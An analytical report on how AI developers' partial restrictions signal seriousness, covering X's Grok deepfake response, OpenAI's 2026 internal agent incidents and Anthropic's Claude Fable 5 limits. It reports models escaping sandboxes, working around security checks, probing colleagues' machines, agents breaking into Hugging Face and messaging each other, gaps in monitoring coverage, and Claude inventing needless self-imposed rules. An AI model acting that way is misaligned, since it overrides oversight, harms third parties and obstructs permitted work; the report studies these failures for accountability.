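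The brief's best-known example is Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude. Anthropic had a working version in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Imbrie and his co-authors interpret the delay as a signal of restraint and class the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, meaning one that recurs.

The same example shows that a company can give up a lot without outsiders noticing. They had never seen the product, so they didn't notice its absence, and later they had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of why it had waited. They had similar trouble judging how much OpenAI lost by pausing training. A restriction on a deployed system is easier to notice because users lose something they already had.

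Patell and Guest add two warnings. They are writing about how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both warnings apply to companies too. First, an insincere sender may accept a loss and wait if the reward for deceiving others is large enough. For example, a company may willingly lose a week of revenue if it hopes to avoid a huge fine. Second, the standard models treat the sender's intentions as fixed, but leaders change and so do their aims. A suspension is therefore evidence of what management wanted at the time, and that may change later.

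### How much an observer can learn

The test given earlier, that an act is worth its cost to a serious developer but not to an unserious one, requires observers to know those costs. They rarely know them well enough to be certain, so they have to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief that a developer is serious:

belief = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

*p* is the observer's belief beforehand, *s* is the probability that a serious developer would take the step, and *u* is the probability that an unserious one would. The numbers in this table are invented.

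| Step | Serious developer (*s*) | Unserious developer (*u*) | Belief if it began at 0.5 | Belief if it began at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap step, such as a mild usage cap | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Removing the feature | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.64 |
| Partial step with a published, dated next step | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A serious developer is more likely to take the easy step than to remove the feature. Removal is still far more convincing, because an unserious developer would rarely copy it. How convincing a step is depends on the ratio of *s* to *u*, and the size of the restriction matters only through its effect on that ratio. The ratio is about 1.1 for the easy step, 4 for the dated step and 7 for removal.

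The last column describes an observer who already distrusts the company. The cheap step barely changes this person's view, and even the dated promise only persuades them that there is an even chance the company is serious. A developer with a poor record needs a costlier measure to earn the same trust.

Observers can also learn later from whether the developer takes the dated step. Suppose serious developers keep such promises 95% of the time and unserious ones 30% of the time. An observer who is 80% confident that the developer is serious becomes 93% confident if it acts on the date and 22% confident if it does not. Observers therefore end up slightly more confident in a developer that keeps its promise than in one that removed the feature on the first day, but people remain exposed to whatever the partial restriction lets through in the meantime.

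A measure can even make a company look worse. Suppose 6 in 10 unserious developers would respond to abuse of a feature by charging for it, because they like the income, but only 3 in 10 serious ones would, because most would block the abuse instead. An observer who initially put the probability that a developer was serious at 0.5 should lower it to 0.33 on seeing the charge. British ministers seem to have reasoned roughly this way about Grok.

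### Grok before the first restriction

xAI launched Grok's image-altering tool in late December 2025, and the abuse began soon afterwards, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. Anyone on X could ask for an altered picture by replying to Grok's account, which then posted the result in public. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, found that use exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared an altered picture of himself.

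The company's early messages conflicted. On 2 January X admitted failures in its safeguards and said it was fixing them, according to Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). But Musk at first laughed at the altered pictures and praised the growth in users, Harrison Dupré writes. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. When journalists asked xAI for comment, it sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

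The CSET brief warns that a sender who gives several signals at once may contradict itself. By 8 January an observer had seen one statement suggesting that X wanted to stop the abuse and several suggesting that it was pleased with the traffic. It would have been reasonable for the observer to start with a probability well below 0.5 that X wanted to stop the abuse.

Pressure from governments was also growing. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. The order runs through the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had indicated he was open to banning X.

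### Two restrictions in a week

The paywall appeared on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, and applied when a user replied publicly to Grok's account. TechSpot reported that non-paying users could still alter pictures on X through the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app. The separate Grok app and website also remained open to them. The paywall's main effect was to remove much of the material from the public feed.

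Paying subscribers kept full use of the tool. One argument for this was that X had their names and card details, so it could identify anyone who broke the law. But Henry Ajder, the deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, called the change "a money grab" and said that many of the accounts altering her photographs were already verified.

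It is unclear whether X lost anything by imposing the paywall. The company gave up some free use at a time of record traffic, but it could gain subscriptions, for which St. Clair had paid $8 a month. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* presented the paywall as an attempt to profit from the abuse. If the new subscriptions were worth more than the lost traffic, even an unserious company would have had an incentive to impose it.

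On 14 January X went further and announced that it had stopped Grok's account from altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to every user on X, including subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked newly generated images of this kind, but only in places where they are illegal.

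An unserious company would have been less willing to impose the second restriction, because it took away from subscribers a feature the first had reserved for them. The restriction was still partial because Grok's other image functions continued on X, and Conger and colleagues found eight days later that people could still make sexual images privately through the app and website.

### What the counts show

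Several groups measured Grok's output in different ways. Conger and colleagues counted sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, included men and children, and classed swimwear and underwear as sexualised. Genevieve Oh, a deepfakes researcher, analysed a single day's output. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and again in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics measured the share of images showing people in minimal clothing. Reuters journalists sent Grok their own requests, which *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes.

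| Period | Measured by | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days before 31 December | Conger and colleagues | Posts collected by an analytics company | 311,762 images of all kinds |
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | Sample of over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| 31 December to 8 January | Conger and colleagues | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; people checked a selection | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
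| 29 December to 8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, with AI-assisted sorting | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| One day in early January | Oh | All-day analysis of the Grok account's images | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 85% of output |
| 13–14 January, after the paywall | AI Forensics | Repeat of its earlier measurement | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
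| 14–16 January, around and after the wider block | Reuters | 55 requests to the Grok chatbot | Grok met 45 |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | 43 requests to the Grok chatbot | Grok met 29 |

All the early measurements showed an enormous problem. Grok's daily output rose about fourteenfold after 31 December, and roughly half of it or more was sexualised. The estimate of total harm is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the original photographs or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Its estimate of 3 million sexualised images therefore includes an unknown number whose subjects had consented. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 in its sample, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

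The effect of the paywall is harder to isolate. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images. The drop that AI Forensics found, from 53% to under 10%, is in the share of revealing images among those Grok still made. Charging for a tool reduces the number of people using it, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining users would make such different requests. More probably, X had begun to filter requests by 13 January, the day before it announced the wider block. AI Forensics also inferred that X had put some safeguards in place. The paywall probably explains much of the fall in volume but little of the fall in share.

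After the wider block, Grok's public account largely ignored the kind of request that X had banned, though it still produced pictures in slightly less revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States tested the chatbot itself, giving it fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and often saying that the person pictured had not consented. It still complied with 82% of the first batch of requests and 67% of the second, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The batches were small, so the difference between them could be chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused every request Reuters tried on them.

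### How governments and regulators replied

Downing Street responded to the paywall on the day it appeared. A spokesperson criticized its effect, saying it was "not a solution". Downing Street also objected to what the choice revealed about X, calling it "insulting" and saying it turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". The spokesperson added that X could evidently move swiftly when it wanted to. This counted further against the company, because its quick action showed that it could have acted sooner.

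Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. X had replied by the deadline, but the regulator wanted to find out whether the company had assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented people from seeing illegal images and removed them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have internet providers block the site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the public would not accept any delay in the investigation.

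SpaceDaily reported that several countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, had banned Grok by 22 January. A ban is strong evidence that a government thought the company's measures were too weak, but it doesn't show whether the government blamed the company's motives or just the images still appearing.

Sarah Rogers of the US State Department accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. Someone who regards the regulator's demand as censorship might see even a strict measure by X as surrender.

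Officials generally applauded the wider block of 14 January, the Irish Examiner reports. The European Commission was more cautious and said it would carefully assess the changes. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its service, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Ofcom acknowledged the new measures but kept its case open to find out what had gone wrong, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026).

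These continuing investigations are weak evidence that regulators considered the second restriction unserious. Most of the duties that Ofcom and the Commission are examining applied before X restricted anything, so regulators would have reason to investigate X's earlier conduct even if they thought the second restriction was serious.

### The cases in late 2026

By early December 2026, none of the main cases, including Ofcom's and the Commission's, had produced a ruling on X's conduct. In an October update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X has not, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned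 Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

That history makes X's response in January less persuasive. If X had identified the danger beforehand, it might have claimed that the paywall was part of a plan, but it had not assessed the tool at all in those reports. Vergnolle concludes that it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system.

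In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws. They argue that weak safeguards were part of the product's appeal and that the company misled the public about how safe the product was. A Russian-language report, *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026), adds that Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each violation and that both states want court orders to stop the alleged conduct.

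Pulso reports that X replied that protecting children was non-negotiable and that it had acted immediately to strengthen Grok's protections when people found ways to abuse it. X also described classifiers that check each request before Grok makes an image and each image afterwards. The word "immediately" is hard to reconcile with the dates. X admitted failures in its safeguards on 2 January, imposed the paywall a week later and took another five days to block the requests for paying users. The states' filings also cite an estimate that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that researchers found were still available a week later.

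Doubts about the later restrictions also continued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found such deepfakes still hosted on Grok's platform. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said removing content after the harm "is not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

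### Would critics have accepted a partial measure that worked?

Critics may have been angry at the paywall simply because it let the abuse continue. They might have welcomed any limit that stopped it, however little X gave up. If so, the theory of signals adds nothing to the explanation. This is consistent with the response from Downing Street's spokesperson, who began by saying that the paywall was not a solution, and with Ajder's main point, which was that it did not change the model.

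The two explanations are hard to separate because the company sacrificed little with the paywall, which had many gaps, and more with the block of 14 January, which worked better on X. Officials' approval of the block therefore fits both explanations. It does count against the idea that a partial measure always looks unserious, since Grok kept running and its app and website remained largely unrestricted. Some officials may have praised the block before they knew how much the app still allowed.

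Ofcom's later conduct supports the simpler explanation. While investigating X, it found that some accounts could see pornography on the service without proving their age. X changed the service to restrict the labelled material consistently, and Ofcom then stopped pursuing that part of the case, though it still monitors the age checks. The repair was narrow, and X made it under investigation, so it is poor evidence of goodwill. Ofcom accepted it anyway because it dealt with the problem, as one would expect from a regulator whose job is to decide whether a company complies with the law, whatever its motives.

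The standalone Grok service, over which Ofcom has weaker powers, is a more complicated example. Ofcom says that, after it contacted the company in January, xAI restricted the service to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results from the end of the month, unless the restriction came later or missed the reporters' requests. Ofcom nevertheless described the restrictions without complaint and listed further limits for British users, including a block on pornographic images. Limits in one country cost a company less than worldwide ones, so anyone looking mainly for costly signals should have been less impressed.

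Politicians and victims paid more attention to X's motive than to the paywall's effect. The paywall might have earned some credit for reducing the number of images if they had cared only about the effect. Downing Street responded the same day, before anyone could have measured the reduction, and judged the design, which kept the tool available to those who paid. St. Clair drew a conclusion about the company's aims from the same fact, much as Hanoi drew one about American will from limited bombing.

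The simpler explanation therefore accounts for most of what regulators did, and signalling helps to explain why the paywall caused offence as well as disappointment. Both explanations lead to similar advice here. Blocking the abusive edits for everyone on 9 January, on X and in the app, while leaving the rest of Grok running, would have stopped more harm and been less attractive to a company that wanted the traffic or the subscriptions. A paywall might have been accepted as a first step if X had announced the wider block at the same time and given a date for it. X did introduce the wider block within five days, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that on 9 January.

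X has since made commitments on another subject that are easier to check. In May 2026 it promised Ofcom to review reports of illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom said it would assess the company's figures every quarter for a year. The first figures met the targets, and Ofcom acknowledged the improvement. Ofcom is still checking the figures against its own tests, and it remains concerned about how effectively X removes illegal material after reviewing a report.

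## Does a partial restriction stop the behaviour?

A restriction can convince regulators that a company is serious without fixing the fault. OpenAI restricted its own internal systems several times in 2026, and it published enough dates for outsiders to follow what happened after each restriction. Most of these cases involve research models that customers never used, but they are still relevant to deployed systems because the models ran on real company computers and some reached computers belonging to other people.

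### The long-running model

The first case is the closest to ordinary use. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model could work unaided for very long periods, and OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what went wrong.

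In one test the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for posting results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its *sandbox*, the isolated virtual computer in which it ran, should have made this impossible, but the model spent an hour finding a way out, where earlier models had given up. In another task it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and said so in its comments to the user. The problem was visible only in the whole sequence, because each action could look acceptable alone.

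OpenAI paused internal use of this model but did not say when or for how long. Staff turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, gave users a better view of its sessions, and built the whole-session monitor described earlier.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

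Some of the missed actions are more worrying than their "low severity" label suggests. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines. Without good reason, it tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Neither action did much damage, partly because of luck in both cases.

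The replay was also an easy test, because staff had designed the safeguards around these failures. Catching them again reveals little about how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI adds that the model did not always repeat its original behaviour when staff replayed a task. The company did not publish the number of replays. If there were 20 independent replays and the monitor missed nothing serious, the rate of serious misses could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 replays with no serious misses.

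Even so, this OpenAI case supports a staged response better than the company's others. Limited use exposed faults that the company's tests had missed, the pause affected one model, and OpenAI has reported no serious repeat in that model's later use.

### A repair that lasted three days

On the day OpenAI published that post, it established that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The timeline it published on 26 August lists much earlier incidents. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal software service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. One team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not understand their significance.

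On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known route to higher permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet and were leaving each other messages again. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. From 13 July they also worked their way into OpenAI's internal networks, until staff found them through a security alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

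The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had given them weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to measure what they could do. The evaluation lacked the usual standing instructions, automatic reviewer and safety classifiers, and OpenAI's monitoring of model reasoning did not cover it. The attack is therefore not evidence that such monitoring fails when switched on.

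The attack is much better evidence about narrow repairs. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Stuck agents were looking for answers elsewhere, and many kept going after they had found one because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check their method. The July repair changed the service the agents had exploited, but it didn't change the impossible tasks or the models, or add the missing monitors, so the agents looked for another way out.

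If OpenAI had suspended the evaluations on 5 July until it understood why agents had overwhelmed an internal service, it would probably have prevented the break-in six days later. The suspension would have delayed internal tests, but no customer would have lost access. This is the clearest case in the sequence for stopping at once, although it benefits from hindsight, since an outage can have many causes. Stopping only the evaluations might also have been too little, because the agents had first learned to communicate and reach the internet in training runs.

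Later tests suggest that the missing safeguards would have mattered. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software to a version of the evaluation could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Evidently, a partial measure can greatly reduce a fault that it addresses.

### Restarting one workload at a time

OpenAI's next response was much wider. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the next day the company shut down the container service, which supplied computing environments for training, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended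 to release. In a 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

Code execution returned fairly quickly in a more limited form. Staff then examined each training run, evaluation or other computing job and decided whether it could safely resume. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued.

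As part of this response, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It did not give exact dates, but its account suggests that the pause fell between 20 July and 6 August. Some RL work on Astra went ahead during those 18 days, and most of the computing power it used went to testing the new safety and security measures. The rest of the work may have run on the few days outside the pause or under exceptions to it.

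On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and confined the model to more secure environments. By OpenAI's measurements, the share of chips working on Astra-class RL fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the RL computing analysed and that the total fell by only about 2%.

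Moving the chips to other work is harmless if only the restricted model has the fault, but less safe if other models share it. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data into a public dataset. Restricting Astra alone would not have addressed Sol's behaviour. OpenAI's new monitoring also covered Sol, so the other work still had some controls, but a developer that restricts one model needs to check which models its staff use instead.

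OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Meanwhile it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model acts as its developer intends. It started the large run on 28 August, 39 days after it had traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI said it did so because the new safety and security requirements were in place, though on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI had set those requirements itself, so its decision is open to the same charge of circularity that critics had made against its promise to halt.

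One encouraging result from this period came from a test in which OpenAI added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test was modelled on a failure OpenAI already knew about. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

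### The September pause

About three weeks after the large run restarted, an internal research model took advantage of a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused RL training and internal use of its most advanced models.

NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but according to OpenAI's account, quoted by The Tribune, the restart was on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September. NDTV's "2" is probably a mistake for "20", because otherwise OpenAI would have waited 18 days before stopping.

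This pause was broader than the earlier ones because it covered OpenAI's frontier models as a group instead of particular workloads. It was also shorter than the hold on the large run. OpenAI describes the stopped work as training, evaluation and internal use, which leaves out customers' use of released models.

Some models kept running inside the company too, because OpenAI used them to test its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using its strongest models to look for ways out of the research environments. Staff fixed the weaknesses the models found, improved the monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training.

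OpenAI said it resumed because it had completed the tests, repairs and improvements. It added that its tests had found no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This explanation is more specific than those it gave for earlier restarts, but "trivially" does not rule out routes that a persistent model could find with effort. The long-running model had taken only an hour to get out of its sandbox.

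Barring internet access for a whole class of work offers some protection against routes nobody has found, whereas the repair of 5 July closed one route and so depended on staff knowing the others. The restriction can still fail if somebody sets it up wrongly, as happened with an earlier set of controls in the September incident.

### What outside reviewers could check

The day before OpenAI explained its restart, two outside researchers published a summary of their review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). One came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. They had spent three weeks studying OpenAI's code, monitor settings and internal documents, and had interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

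OpenAI's own tests and the outside review both found weaknesses that could have let agents exceed their limits or escape monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The findings are older than their publication date suggests. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July or earlier, so it is poor evidence about the system in place when training resumed in October. It is more useful for understanding the period when OpenAI had restored the long-running model, reported no serious circumvention and missed the agents on its software service.

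For models at least as capable as GPT-5.5, the reviewers estimated that between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. At 75% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the failures in the traffic it covers would catch about two-thirds of all failures, if failures are spread evenly. It would catch fewer if failures are more common in the uncovered work, as they were in July. OpenAI later said that it monitors all internal deployments with tools, which would close much of this gap if the monitoring works as described.

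The reviewers had close access but limited independence. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive material. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They called the review a pilot and expected later ones to be more transparent.

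### Why the next failure got through

OpenAI's measures repeatedly dealt with the fault it knew about and left room for another.

| Response | What it covered | Later or newly discovered failure | Why the response did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and new monitoring for the long-running model | Staff use of that model | July break-in by agents under evaluation | The evaluations ran without the monitoring |
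| Repair begun on 5 July | A known route to higher permissions, exposed credentials | Agents back on the internet by 8 July | The agents found another route |
| Restrictions from 20 July to late August | Code execution, internet access and monitoring in research | Limited internet access by a research model in September | A configuration error left a gap |

The first two rows favour a broader stop. In each, OpenAI restricted only the model or route it had identified, but the cause extended beyond it. In the first row, the agents' unauthorised messages began in May, possibly before OpenAI paused the long-running model. The later attack was partly an existing problem that the first response had missed.

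The September failure was different because OpenAI's restrictions were by then supposed to cover internet access, but they weren't carried out correctly. A longer suspension would have delayed the failure, but would have prevented it only if staff had used the extra time to find the error. They had already tested their research environments during the two-week pause, and either the tests missed the error or it appeared later. OpenAI based the October restart on a larger search of the same general kind, which may have worked better but cannot guarantee that no errors remain.

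These events also give some support to responding in stages, because the intermediate measures may have made the September failure smaller and easier to catch, though they did not prevent it. In the summer, the agents broke into another company during the 68 days between their first message and the alert that exposed them. OpenAI says that it contained the unauthorised access in September and that the access was brief and limited.

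Running models under restrictions produced evidence that a complete shutdown could not have. Staff learned that Sol attacked decoys more often than Astra, and that their own agents could find flaws in the research environments. But most of this evidence came from purpose-built tests, which a developer can continue while suspending ordinary use. The long-running model is the exception, since its faults first appeared in real work.

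When a fault's cause and extent are unknown, the evidence favours stopping the affected work broadly at first, except for isolated tests. A narrower limit makes more sense once those tests show what the fault depends on. OpenAI moved roughly towards this broader initial response over the year, from a repair to one service in early July to a pause across its frontier models in September.

### How far OpenAI's own account can be trusted

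Nearly all the dates and results come from OpenAI, which was reporting on its own conduct. It had reasons to admit some failures, particularly after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but it also chose what to measure and which incidents to describe in detail. Words such as "serious" and "low severity" reflect its judgement, which outsiders cannot check because they do not have the logs.

When a model stops misbehaving after a pause, the reason may be the new training, the monitoring, a change in its tasks or chance, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different response. OpenAI introduced many of these changes together. Fortune reported that OpenAI also told reporters its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which makes it even harder to match each measure with one fault.

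The number of known incidents can also rise because a company is looking harder. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, after a broad review that began with the July attack. The problem therefore extended well beyond Hugging Face. Without knowing when each incident happened and how much activity OpenAI examined, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions made such incidents rarer.

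California's lawsuit in November alleged 80 incidents, which is a different measure from the number of organisations notified. A more useful record would give the number of incidents each month, the amount of agent activity they arose from and the share of that activity that monitors covered, with an outside reviewer checking a sample of the logs. Outsiders could then compare the incident rate before and after each restriction. One company's record still would not show whether the same measures would work on another developer's models, which may have different faults and run under different controls.

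## What do restrictions cost operators, and how do operators read them?

OpenAI's restrictions on its research systems mostly inconvenienced its own staff. Restricting a released model also burdens operators, who usually know much less than the developer about the reason. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 faced two very different restrictions within four days. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June with a hidden limit on some AI research, then switched it off for everyone on Friday evening.

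Anthropic aimed the hidden limit at what some people might use Fable 5 for, and the shutdown followed a government order about a reported way round the model's safeguards. Neither restriction was a response to misbehaviour by the model, so the episodes can't show whether a restriction would stop a model from misbehaving. They are better evidence about operators, who face the same broken applications and much the same guesswork whatever the developer's reason for acting.

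### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5's safeguards sent requests that touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice. Fable 5 itself answered requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but Anthropic had deliberately made those answers weaker and did not notify the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the only disclosure of this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

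According to Infobae, Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival models, which its terms of service already prohibited. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's practical reason for hiding the limit, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few harmless requests caught by mistake.

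Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the effect could be much larger for a few people. Suppose one in every 1,000 users works on AI development, and these users send as many requests per person as everyone else but account for all the affected traffic. The limit would then weaken 30% of the answers they receive.

The complaints began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side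 with Anthropic.

Howard and Ball read the limit as a signal. Their suspicion was reasonable because the limit, like X's paywall, might have benefited the company that imposed it. The secrecy also did practical harm. A researcher who receives a deliberately weak answer may conclude that a sound method doesn't work and abandon it.

On 10 June Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised to send flagged requests visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and to return a reason for each refusal through the API. The hidden limit had lasted a day or two. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison wanted it dropped. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first.

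Most operators should still prefer visible restrictions. An application that receives a reason for a refusal can send the request to another model or tell its user what happened. It can't do either when it receives a weak answer that looks normal.

### Allegations of sabotage in November

Five months later, users again accused Anthropic of sabotage. They said Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects with many exchanges and accumulated instructions in one session. Infobae reports that Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He acknowledged that hiding the June limits had been a mistake.

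Arbus attributed some of the complaints to an "excess of caution". During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in the later Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. Arbus suggested that users ask Claude to review its self-imposed rules and delete the unnecessary ones. Anthropic was working on a fix but gave no date. It also asked users for the identifiers of affected sessions to check whether one of the withdrawn restrictions was involved.

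The explanation is plausible because the fault also slows Anthropic's own staff, which would make little sense if the aim were to hold back competitors. But outsiders cannot inspect the sessions, and they knew that the company had once hidden this kind of limit. Earlier in 2026, developers had also complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

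That history changes how a reasonable customer interprets a failure. Suppose long projects stall 20% of the time for ordinary reasons, and 60% of the time if the developer is secretly limiting them. After one stalled project, a customer who had put the chance of a secret limit at 1% should raise it to about 3%, while a customer who had put it at 30%, because the company has done it before, should raise it to about 56%. Withdrawing the hidden limit did not restore these customers' earlier trust.

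Arbus added that Anthropic had trained a newer model, Fable 5.2, to stay close to Opus 5.5 in language-model research. He meant this as reassurance, but a suspicious customer could take it to mean Anthropic was limiting the new model to that level.

### The shutdown of 12 June

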